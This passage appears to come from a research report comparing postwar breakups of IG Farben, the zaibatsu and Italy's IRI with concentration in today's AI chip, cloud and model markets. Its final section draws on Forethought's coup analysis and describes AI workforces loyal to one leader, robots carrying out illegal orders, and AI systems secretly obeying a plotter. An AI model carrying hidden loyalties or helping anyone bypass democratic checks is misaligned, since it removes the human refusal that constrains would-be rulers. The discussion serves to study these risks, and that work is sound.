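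Opposition from business delayed the law for years and weakened it. Erhard's plan to break up dominant companies was dropped, and West Germany had no general merger control until 1973. Poege notes that the government committed itself to a policy of no further breakups. But the law did address the danger from cartels, which the division of IG Farben had not. The Nazis had controlled many industries through cartels of small and medium-sized firms, and with fewer such cartels, a new ruler would have had fewer ready-made organizations to take over.

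### Business influence after the breakups

Large companies and the government stayed close after the breakups. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, often preferred informal advice from businessmen to the views of his own party's legislators or Erhard's ministry. His advisers included the president of the main industry federation and Hermann Josef Abs of Deutsche Bank. Bücher presented the dispersal panel's first results to Adenauer in person in November 1949, and Abs later recalled that the chancellor based his decisions about IG Farben on the panel's reports.

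The panel also went beyond its job by drafting its own versions of the competition law and a law on workers' representation. Bücher believed that parliament and political parties should not decide important economic questions. Müller concludes that the Allied plan backfired, because the Americans had wanted a democratic state free of business influence but gave businessmen a role they would probably not have gained otherwise.

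This was a real loss of democratic oversight, but well short of authoritarian capture. The panel escaped parliamentary control over one decision, largely because the Allies had kept German politicians out. Elsewhere, business could delay laws it disliked but could not always stop them, as the cartel law showed. Müller's evidence also includes no direct comparison with an intact IG Farben. With three large chemical companies, Adenauer may have depended less on any one of them. Under a dictator, rivalry among them could have been a weakness, since Hayes found that German executives in the 1930s feared losing ground to more cooperative competitors.

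## The breakup of Japan's zaibatsu, and what deconcentration did for democracy

In Japan the Americans started with the owners, whereas in Germany the Allies split up companies but let most shareholders keep their stakes in the pieces. General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters, which ran the occupation from 1945 to 1952, held the zaibatsu partly responsible for the war and set out to end the families' control of industry. Yafeh (2003) reports in *An International Perspective of Corporate Groups and Their Prospects* that the four largest groups held about a quarter of all paid-in corporate capital when the war ended. Miyajima and Kawamoto report that the nine largest held only 19 percent in 1937, so some of that concentration was recent.

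### Taking the shares from the families

The families ran their groups through holding companies, so occupation headquarters had the Japanese government set up a Holding Company Liquidation Commission to seize those companies' shares and sell them. On October 8, 1946, commissioners took 46 boxes of stocks and bonds, worth 1.25 billion yen, from the Mitsui and Mitsubishi head offices to a bank under armed guard. Ericson (2021), in *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families*, writes that by late 1947 the commission had custody of the shares owned by 83 holding companies. In March 1947 the government also named 56 members of ten family groups, who had to hand over their personal securities and resign from their company posts.

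The commission offered shares first to each company's employees and then to people who lived near its branches and factories. It sold the rest through brokers and at auction. By March 1950, employees had bought about 39 percent of what it had sold. Yafeh cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of all corporate assets in Japan changed hands. Around 1949, individuals owned roughly 70 percent of shares.

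Many historians have described the program as confiscation. The original plan was to pay the families in bonds that they could not sell or borrow against for ten years, but Noda Iwajirō, who later chaired the commission, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues persuaded headquarters to pay cash instead. Noda had reason to stress how fairly he had treated the families, since one of them, the Ōkura, later hired him to run its hotel chain. Ericson's figures partly support him. The net assets of the 56 family members fell by only 17 percent in nominal terms between 1945 and 1950, but by 97 percent after adjusting for inflation. A separate wealth tax, which the finance ministry had designed to pay off war debt, took 85 percent of the ten family groups' taxable assets.

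### The purge of executives

In January 1947 the occupation extended its purge of wartime leaders to business. It removed senior managers who had worked between 1937 and 1945 at any firm with a net worth above 100 million yen, according to a 2018 research summary from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The rule applied regardless of what a manager had done at the firm. Under it, 1,335 executives lost their posts in private companies, but the list of firms left out six of Mitsui's 22 main subsidiaries.

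MacArthur worried that the families could still exert influence through relatives and loyal managers. A January 1948 law therefore made 309 relatives leave high-ranking posts in zaibatsu companies and barred them from returning for ten years. The law also applied to executives the families had appointed. After exemptions, 2,798 officers had to leave, though some had already lost their jobs in the first purge. But headquarters lifted the restrictions on the families in July 1951 and let purged executives return.

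### The laws of 1947 and the retreat of 1948

Japan's Antimonopoly Act of 1947 prohibited cartels and holding companies and created a Fair Trade Commission to enforce it. That July, the occupation headquarters ordered the Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading companies, which had handled about 18 and 10 percent of Japan's foreign trade, to dissolve immediately. Wakui (2021), in *Zaibatsu Break-ups*, counts 170 successors to Mitsui's trading company and 120 to Mitsubishi's.

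A second law, passed in December 1947, let the liquidation commission break up other large companies. It covered any private business whose relative size, or combined position in several lines of business, restricted competition or made it hard for others to operate independently. The law was supposed to make Japan more democratic, but Miwa and Ramseyer (2005), in *The Good Occupation*, report that the American headquarters twice stopped Japanese legislators from debating the bill in order to get it passed.

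Miwa and Ramseyer are openly hostile to the program, which they compare to bombing the Fortune 500. The scale they describe helps explain why it met so much resistance. Edward Welsh, head of the antitrust division at headquarters, first planned to liquidate about 500 firms. The initial list named 325, which together held about two thirds of all paid-in capital.

Opposition in Washington grew quickly. James Lee Kauffman, a New York lawyer who had practiced in Tokyo before the war, obtained the confidential American policy paper behind the law, and Newsweek published his criticisms in late 1947. William Draper, the under secretary of the army, warned that the plan "would make Japan a permanent ward of the United States." The Truman administration had abandoned the paper by March 1948, and an American review board then helped scale back the program. *Antitrust in Japan* (Hadley, 1970) describes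 how the Japanese government resisted while appearing to comply, and how American planners began to put recovery ahead of reform as the Cold War developed. General Clay had put German recovery first for similar reasons.

By Wakui's count, the commission in the end split 18 of the 325 companies, less than 6 percent. It divided Nippon Steel, Oji Paper and Dainippon Beer into competing firms, and made the Mitsui and Mitsubishi mining companies put their different businesses into separate companies. Some of the splits were temporary. Nippon Steel's two main successors merged again in 1970, but the beer company's successors, now Asahi and Sapporo, remained rivals.

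### How the keiretsu formed

Many of the new individual shareholders sold their shares soon after the Tokyo Stock Exchange reopened in 1949. By the early 1950s other companies and banks owned most of the large firms. Many former zaibatsu companies bought small stakes in one another, forming the first keiretsu, looser groups that succeeded the Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo zaibatsu. Three more groups formed around large banks in the late 1960s.

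Scholars disagree about why this happened. One common explanation is that managers wanted friendly shareholders to protect them from hostile takeovers. Yafeh finds this more plausible for the 1960s, when Japan was opening to foreign capital, than for the early 1950s, when it is hard to say who the raiders could have been. He suggests that many individuals were too poor to keep their savings in shares. Franks, Mayer and Miyajima (2014), in *The Ownership of Japanese Corporations in the 20th Century*, emphasize later events. Banks and companies took stakes in distressed firms in the 1950s, bought shares from failed investment funds in the 1960s, and received new shares at a discount in the 1970s.

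Japanese governments also made regrouping easier. Amendments to the Antimonopoly Act in 1949 and 1953 relaxed the limits on companies and banks owning shares in other firms. Wakui adds that the government cut the Fair Trade Commission's staff from 305 to 241 in 1952, while the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) organized cartels and encouraged mergers.

The keiretsu resembled the zaibatsu in name and membership, but nobody controlled them from the top. A zaibatsu family could give orders through its holding company. The heads of the main keiretsu companies met regularly in "presidents' clubs," but no company owned the others. In 1990, other group members held about 25 percent of the shares in a typical core Mitsubishi or Sumitomo company. Banks and insurers accounted for most such shareholdings, and one manufacturer often held less than 1 percent of another. If 25 companies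 each own 1 percent of a firm, together they can help it fight off a takeover, but none of them alone can tell its managers what to do.

Family control did not return on any large scale. Ōkura Kishichirō regained one hotel and golf resort when its employees sold him their shares, and in the mid-1990s a great-grandson of Mitsubishi's founder ran Mitsubishi Bank. Ericson considers such cases far short of a restoration. The Americans succeeded in removing the families, but banks and companies replaced them instead of the millions of small investors the Americans had wanted.

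### Effects on companies and competition

The occupation forced Japanese companies to change their ownership, so economists have used the breakup to study whether it matters who owns a company. This is normally hard to test because owners can adjust their stakes to suit each firm. A company that needs close supervision may attract one large shareholder, while a company that does not may have thousands of small ones. If each has the ownership that suits it best, comparing their profits will show no link with ownership, even though forcing either one to change would hurt it.

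Miwa and Ramseyer (2003), in *Does Ownership Matter*, compared ownership and profitability at 637 Japanese firms in 1953 and 710 firms in 1958. They reasoned that if the forced sales had left companies with unsuitable owners, profitability should be correlated with ownership at first, and the correlation should disappear as shares changed hands. They found a correlation in 1953 but not in 1958, whether they tested for a straight line, a curve or a line that changes slope at certain points.

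Yafeh's earlier study, *Corporate ownership, profitability, and bank-firm ties* (1995), used data from a report to MacArthur to compare companies affected by the reforms with others in their industries. The affected companies tended to do worse, and those that performed worst in the early 1950s were the ones where the occupation had taken and resold the largest share of the stock. Yafeh attributes this to scattered shareholders who supervised managers too loosely.

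The two studies agree that the reforms hurt companies for a few years, but they differ on how the companies recovered. Yafeh suggests that each firm's main bank may have taken over supervising its managers. Miwa and Ramseyer found no evidence that former zaibatsu firms tried to strengthen their ties to banks between 1953 and 1958. Their data end before the banks acquired many of the stakes that Franks and colleagues describe, so both studies could be right about different periods.

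Neither study can easily isolate the effect of ownership, because much else happened to these companies. Many lost their top managers in the purges. In November 1945 headquarters also ordered the Japanese government not to pay the 91.8 billion yen it owed to firms for war production, which left many of them insolvent. Scholars also disagree about whether the zaibatsu had been good owners. Miwa and Ramseyer think these firms prospered because they were more efficient than their rivals, but preliminary results in *Corporate Governance and Performance in Twentieth-Century Japan* suggest that neither zaibatsu nor keiretsu membership improved a company's performance.

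A company can change owners without losing market share, so the effect on competition is a separate question. In *Effects of the Deconcentration Measures in Japan*, the University of Tokyo economist Uekusa (1977) studied the 25 years after the occupation and concluded that dissolving the zaibatsu and splitting companies significantly reduced concentration, both within markets and across the economy, at least during the 1950s. Government policy then gradually worked against these gains, which fits Wakui's account of a ministry that encouraged mergers and cartels. Uekusa's finding also suggests that the program achieved more than the figure of 18 companies implies, because dissolving the holding companies created many independent firms without splitting any of their subsidiaries.

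### Other explanations for why democracy lasted

Japan and West Germany both remained democracies after the occupations ended, but so much changed in the 1940s that it is very hard to say how much deconcentration contributed to this. Defeat discredited the old rulers, and the occupiers dissolved both countries' armed forces, purged officials and imposed or supervised new constitutions. Unions became legal again and grew quickly. Both economies then expanded for two decades, and American troops stayed to protect the two countries.

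Some of these changes dealt more directly with the causes of the collapse of party government. The 1947 constitution ruled out the kind of independent army that had bypassed the cabinet in the 1930s. It renounced war, made the cabinet answerable to parliament and required every minister to be a civilian. The evidence that the army's independence brought down party government is much stronger than the evidence that the zaibatsu did. If the zaibatsu played only a small part in the collapse, breaking them up probably did little to prevent another one.

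Breaking up the zaibatsu could still have helped by making the new democracy more popular. Before the war many Japanese thought Mitsui and Mitsubishi had bought the main political parties, and extremists exploited their anger. After 1947 the zaibatsu families no longer controlled big business, which removed a target for that anger. But land reform may have done as much to reduce it. Miwa and Ramseyer write that the reform took farmland from 3.7 million owners, for far less than its market value, and gave it to the people who farmed it. The wealth tax also hit the zaibatsu families hard, and would have done so even if they had kept their companies.

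The occupation makes the first years after the war a poor test of whether deconcentration protected Japan's democracy. New democracies are often most fragile at the start, so deconcentration might have mattered most then. But until 1952 anyone who tried to become a dictator would have faced the American army. By the time Japan governed itself, the retreat from deconcentration was well under way and companies were already buying one another's shares.

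### Italy's IRI

Italy is a useful comparison because it went through many of the same changes without a similar breakup. In 1933 Mussolini's government founded the Institute for Industrial Reconstruction (IRI), a state holding company, to rescue the country's largest banks. IRI took over the banks' shares in industrial companies, which gave the state control of much of Italy's steel, shipbuilding and telephone industries.

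Italy's postwar governments kept IRI and expanded it. IRI built motorways, ran the national airline and owned RAI, which had a legal monopoly on national television into the 1980s. The government did not wind up IRI until 2000. Italy also had no general competition law until 1990, more than thirty years after West Germany. Yet Italy held free elections throughout this period.

| | Japan | West Germany | Italy |
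|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of large companies | Holding companies dissolved, 18 companies split | IG Farben, steel combines and big banks split | IRI kept |
| Later changes | Keiretsu formed | Banks reunited, steel firms merged | IRI expanded |
| New constitution in force | 1947 | 1949 | 1948 |
| Armed forces | Abolished, new forces from 1954 | Abolished, new army from 1955 | Kept |
| American security commitment | Treaty signed in 1951 | NATO from 1955 | NATO from 1949 |

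IRI put banks, factories and television under one state body, so on Crane's reasoning it should have been very useful to a ruler who wanted to escape democratic limits. But no Italian prime minister was secure enough to use it that way, because most governments were coalitions that lasted about a year and needed the support of both houses of parliament. The parties instead used IRI for patronage, giving jobs and investment to their supporters. In 1975 parliament took over supervision of the broadcaster RAI from the cabinet, which reduced the government's power over television without breaking up IRI.

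Italy therefore shows that a democracy can survive for decades with a large industrial combine inherited from a dictatorship. But Italy may have been lucky, and one case is not enough to conclude that keeping such a combine is safe. One party also dominated Italian politics more than the country's elections suggest. The Christian Democrats took part in every government from the end of the war until 1994, helped by their control of public companies.

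### What the postwar cases permit

*The Failings of Post-War Japanese Antitrust Reforms* (Gregory Hayes, 2025) concludes that the reforms failed to prevent the keiretsu from forming, but that the keiretsu did not stop Japan from becoming a democracy, growing rapidly or reducing inequality. This is good evidence against the view that democracy requires permanently low concentration. West Germany, where the big banks reunited and steel companies merged again, supports the same conclusion.

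Showing that deconcentration made no difference is much harder. Suppose that Japan and West Germany each had a 10 percent chance of losing democracy within twenty years, and that breaking up large companies cut that risk to 5 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance that both democracies survived would be 81 percent without the breakups and about 90 percent with them. Halving the risk would be a great achievement, but both democracies would probably survive either way.

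The cases also did not test Crane's main claim, because no postwar leader in Japan, West Germany or Italy set out to remove the remaining checks on their power. The survival of these democracies could mean that concentration is harmless, or that it is dangerous only when such a leader comes to power.

Japan provides some evidence that a government can control industry through cartels without becoming a dictatorship. The Nazis used cartels this way, and so did MITI from the 1950s, with the help of laws that exempted its cartels from Japan's cartel ban. But Japan still had contested elections and independent courts. In 1974 the Fair Trade Commission, another public body, filed a criminal case against oil companies over price and output agreements that MITI had facilitated.

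### Removing owners and changing markets

The German and Japanese programs dealt with different sources of power. Breaking up IG Farben changed the market but at first left the same owners in place. In Japan, the lasting achievement was removing the owners. Mari Sako of Oxford University wrote for 360info in 2023 that the families' political connections did not return either, even after Japan lifted its ban on holding companies in 1997. Yafeh found no evidence that keiretsu had special political influence.

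Big business as a whole still had plenty of influence. The Liberal Democratic Party governed Japan without interruption from 1955 to 1993, and for most of that time the main business federation coordinated large corporate donations to it. Removing the families had ended their personal control over companies, but the companies could still fund politics together.

Removing an owner can also be reversed. After the war an American court sentenced Alfried Krupp to twelve years in prison and confiscated his fortune. In January 1951 the American high commissioner freed him and restored his property, and two years later he was running the firm again. Ericson thinks Krupp was treated much worse than the zaibatsu families, yet only he got his company back. Japan had dissolved the holding companies and sold the families' shares to others, so lifting the ban on individuals in 1951 did not restore the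 families' control.

Taking power from owners protects democracy only if that power doesn't pass to someone more dangerous. Japan's wartime government had already taken much of the zaibatsu families' control over their companies, which made the companies more useful to the military regime. The occupation removed the same families, but it sold their shares to many buyers and banned holding companies so that nobody could easily take the families' place. A government that removes a company's leaders and chooses their successors is acting more like the wartime regime than the occupation, even if it says it is limiting private power.

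## How concentrated frontier AI development is

AI development depends on several layers of mostly separate companies, unlike a large zaibatsu, which could own mines, a bank and a trading company. Some layers are much more concentrated than others. One company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, three companies sell most of the world's cloud services, and at least three developers have models of similar ability.

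### Chips and the factories that make them

AI chips are processors designed for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run models. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025. Its chips are more powerful than average, so they provided a larger share of the computing capacity in use, over 66 percent. Google came second by volume, mainly with chips for its own data centers, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller shares.

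Nvidia's 66 percent share of capacity alone adds 66² = 4,356 to the HHI. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. Nvidia's lead may have shrunk since its share was measured. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (a 2022 Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of measurement).

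Manufacturing is even more concentrated than design. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. In 2026 Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD were all moving their newest chips to the same TSMC production process, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore still depends on the same factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-speed memory the chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features onto silicon.

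IG Farben's main plants were in Germany, where the regime could give it orders, but no single government has that kind of authority over all of today's bottleneck companies, such as TSMC, ASML and the Korean memory makers. The United States and its allies can still use export controls to deny chips and equipment to others. Huawei, for example, lost access to TSMC and now relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

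### Computing power and cloud services

Most AI computing power belongs to hyperscalers, the companies with the largest networks of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

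The most recent market shares are for cloud services, which include ordinary business computing as well as AI. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. Alibaba and Oracle had 4 percent each, SpaceX had 3 percent, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2 percent each. Another twelve companies had around 1 percent each. The HHI is therefore roughly:

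26² + 19² + 16² + 2(4²) + 3² + 3(2²) + 12(1²) = 1,358

The remaining providers are so small that they could add only about 10 points. By this measure the market is not highly concentrated, and its concentration has fallen slightly. The three leaders' combined share barely changed in a year, but their individual shares became more equal as Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three.

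Narrower definitions of the market give much higher scores. One alternative is to count only the three largest cloud providers. Another is to look at which developers use computing power rather than who sells it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading American developers were using in December 2025. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.62 million.

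| Market | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud services, all providers | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | about 1,360 |
| Cloud services, three largest only | Amazon 43%, Microsoft 31%, Google 26% | about 3,475 |
| Computing power used by the five developers | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | about 2,220 |
| AI chips in use, by capacity | Nvidia over 66% | above 4,300 |
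| ASML's type of lithography machine | ASML 100% | 10,000 |

Neither cloud figure describes a frontier developer's choices very well. The three-provider figure leaves out Oracle and CoreWeave, which OpenAI also rents from. The figure for all providers includes Salesforce, but a developer could not train a frontier model on its business software.

The figure for the five developers leaves out Chinese companies and everyone else who uses AI chips. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers. If the five used half of the world's total, each one's share would halve and its square would fall to a quarter, so together they would add only about 555 points. The narrower market of five developers is more useful for assessing who can build the most capable models today. But Google and Meta also run many AI chips for search and advertising,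 and they could move some of these to model training.

### Models, revenue and capital

The best available measure of how concentrated AI capability is is the distance between developers, because capability can't be divided into market shares. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on it in October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with another Anthropic model, which put Google closer to the top than it had been since February. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) puts the three companies within a few months of each other over the previous couple of years.

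Such comparisons mostly cover models that developers have released. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for general release. If one developer withholds a model much stronger than any its rivals have, public scores will understate its lead.

More computing power has not guaranteed a better model. OpenAI used almost 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet their models were tied in October 2026. Anthropic may have narrowed the computing gap by then, since its spending on computing was growing faster than OpenAI's.

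Revenue is a poor measure of who uses AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August, but Google's cloud revenue of $30.7 billion in the third quarter includes much besides AI models. Revenue figures also leave out models that companies download and run for free. Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese models but have paid the models' developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Revenue shares would therefore make AI use look more concentrated than it is.

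Investment is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

### Shared suppliers and investors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are rivals, but they depend on each other and on the same suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Google therefore supplies one of its closest competitors. SpaceX, which trains its own models, has begun renting data center capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

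Some suppliers also own part of their customers. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Microsoft could then profit from the success of two rival developers.

The HHI does not measure these ties, and it would also have missed the shared financial control that Roosevelt warned about in 1938. A supplier could raise a developer's costs or refuse it more capacity, and a shareholder in two rivals has less to gain from fierce competition between them. The ties are not, however, evidence that the developers collude.

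Ties between cloud companies and AI developers can also reduce concentration. Anthropic was able to compete with OpenAI and Google without first building its own data centers because other companies rented it theirs. If every cloud company had kept its chips for its own models, there would probably be fewer frontier developers.

### Why entry has become harder

The cost of computing is the biggest obstacle for a new developer. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies that have published breakdowns. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends about 90 times as much per year as it did in 2023, when it was already a serious competitor. A company following the same path now would need far more money before it had many customers.

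Even a well-funded newcomer may not be able to buy enough chips, because AI companies want more than the industry can make. Long-term contracts help established developers secure future capacity, which leaves less for newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI thinks the top developers may capture a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. Their growth would then depend more on how quickly chipmakers can expand, which could slow them down without making it easier for others to catch up.

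Mergers can also reduce the number of independent developers. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2026. John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group quoted by Haranas, expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. If these companies fail or merge, developers will have fewer alternatives to the hyperscalers.

### Falling prices

Once a developer has reached a given level of capability, using a model at that level soon becomes much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, hard sciences and games of skill over three years. The cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which compounds to a roughly 13-fold drop in a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

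Costs fall fastest for new capabilities, by about 66 percent a quarter at first but only 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge extra for a new capability for a short time before competition and better technology push the price down. If so, a lead brings high profits only briefly.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark costs imperfectly reflect what AI costs in practice. Some prices may also be low because developers are selling at a loss to win customers.

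The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that cheaper AI helps the leading developers as well as small competitors, because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye's best example supports this argument. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for $0.0004. Users benefited greatly, but the same company supplied both models. These figures measure the cost of running a model, so they do not show that a newcomer can train a frontier model for less.

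### Open-weight models and Chinese developers

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take back copies that users already have. Such models therefore weaken the leaders' control over AI. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026.

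How far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones depends on the model and the task. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. The lag can also depend on whether developers could see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public scores may understate the lag.

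Many American companies find Chinese open-weight models good enough. In November 2026 the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation of why American businesses adopt them. They found that the models were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help guests and hosts and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

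The chairs, both Republicans, consider this a security risk and want American developers to offer competitive open-weight models. Their evidence also shows that open weights are a limited check on concentration. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, so a company can become dependent on a model even when it has its own copy. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Foreign users would still have their existing copies, but these would gradually fall behind newer models.

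Chinese developers may also be less independent of the American leaders than they appear. The chairs write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. While such copying works, it limits how long a leader can keep its advantage, so the gap could widen if American companies became better at preventing it.

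China's shortage of computing power makes it harder for its developers to take the lead. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier, helped partly by state investment and subsidized computing.

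### Whether AI research by AI would widen the gap

Cotra argues that a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. If the leader reaches that point three months before its rivals, it can use its AI systems to build better ones, which speed up its research further. By the time its rivals reach the same point, the leader's systems may be vastly more powerful than theirs.

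Open-weight models lag the frontier by an average of four months, which corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate of about 2 points a month, a three-month lead is about 6 points. If progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would be about 60 points. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the index would keep rising steadily, but it shows how the capability gap could grow even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind.

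The size of the effect depends on how sharply research speeds up. Followers would also accelerate once they reached the same point, and they could close much of the gap if the leader then ran into diminishing returns. Computing power may also limit the speedup, because faster AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A chip shortage could slow the leader, but it could also protect a leader that already had the most chips.

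*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that it is misleading, even if progress is rapid, to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the work of one firm where a few people make the decisions. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Today's industry partly fits this view, since frontier developers depend on outside chipmakers, and companies without their own frontier models can adapt those that others release.

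But a broad ecosystem can depend on a few companies. Thousands of businesses can build products on Claude or Qwen without being able to train a replacement, and all the leading American developers need TSMC to make their chips. A company could also rely on many suppliers to reach the frontier and then keep its best model for its own use. The ecosystem view therefore gives more reason to doubt that one firm will do everything than to doubt that one firm will gain a large lead.

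## How advanced AI could change the way power is seized and kept

Rulers have always needed soldiers to use force, officials to apply the laws, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, which is why the German army's oath to Hitler in August 1934 mattered so much. AI systems that could do these jobs would weaken this check on power, because whoever controlled them would need far fewer people to cooperate.

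### Why coups need cooperation

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes two kinds of coup in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use or threaten force to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office gradually removes the checks on their power, as happened in Venezuela. Hitler's consolidation of power was an unusually fast executive coup.

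The success of a military coup depends heavily on what soldiers expect one another to do. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the rest of the army that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the top generals support them. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers preferred the old government, because they would not know how many people agreed with them.

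Even then, the new rulers need people to run the country. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through much of society. The leader of an executive coup also needs a broad coalition and has to offer its members justifications they can accept.

Refusal to cooperate is an unreliable check on those seizing power. The German army swore an oath to Hitler, and the steel executives who resisted Göring gave way when he threatened them with prosecution. Refusal has been a stronger check in established democracies, where military coups are very rare. Davidson thinks an American president would struggle to get soldiers to help overturn the law, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Such countries may therefore have the most to lose if AI replaces the people who could refuse.

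### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

A leader could acquire a loyal AI workforce without planning a coup. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for what to do when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out some illegal orders. Writing a better rule would be hard because the authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis.

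Replacing soldiers would require robots that can do everything a soldier does, and an army that has deployed them widely. The army would not need to be fully automated. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the systems secretly obeyed the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing. As of 2026, no army is close to having robots that can fully replace its soldiers.

Replacing officials with AI would be comparatively easy, because much of their work happens on computers. Governments often leave laws unenforced because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could search every opponent's records and prosecute them for offenses that usually go unpunished. Turkey's government used tax and financial regulators against media owners, but it needed human officials to do it.

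Models in 2026 already have some of the necessary skills. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A government would also have to connect such models to its records and let them act without officials who might object. That would be much easier than building an army of robots, so AI could plausibly help a leader consolidate power long before it could help anyone stage a military coup.

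If AI replaced most workers, strikes would lose much of their force, and a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse," in which governments funded by natural resources become less accountable because they depend less on taxing citizens. This effect would require far more automation than any country has in 2026.

### Hidden loyalties

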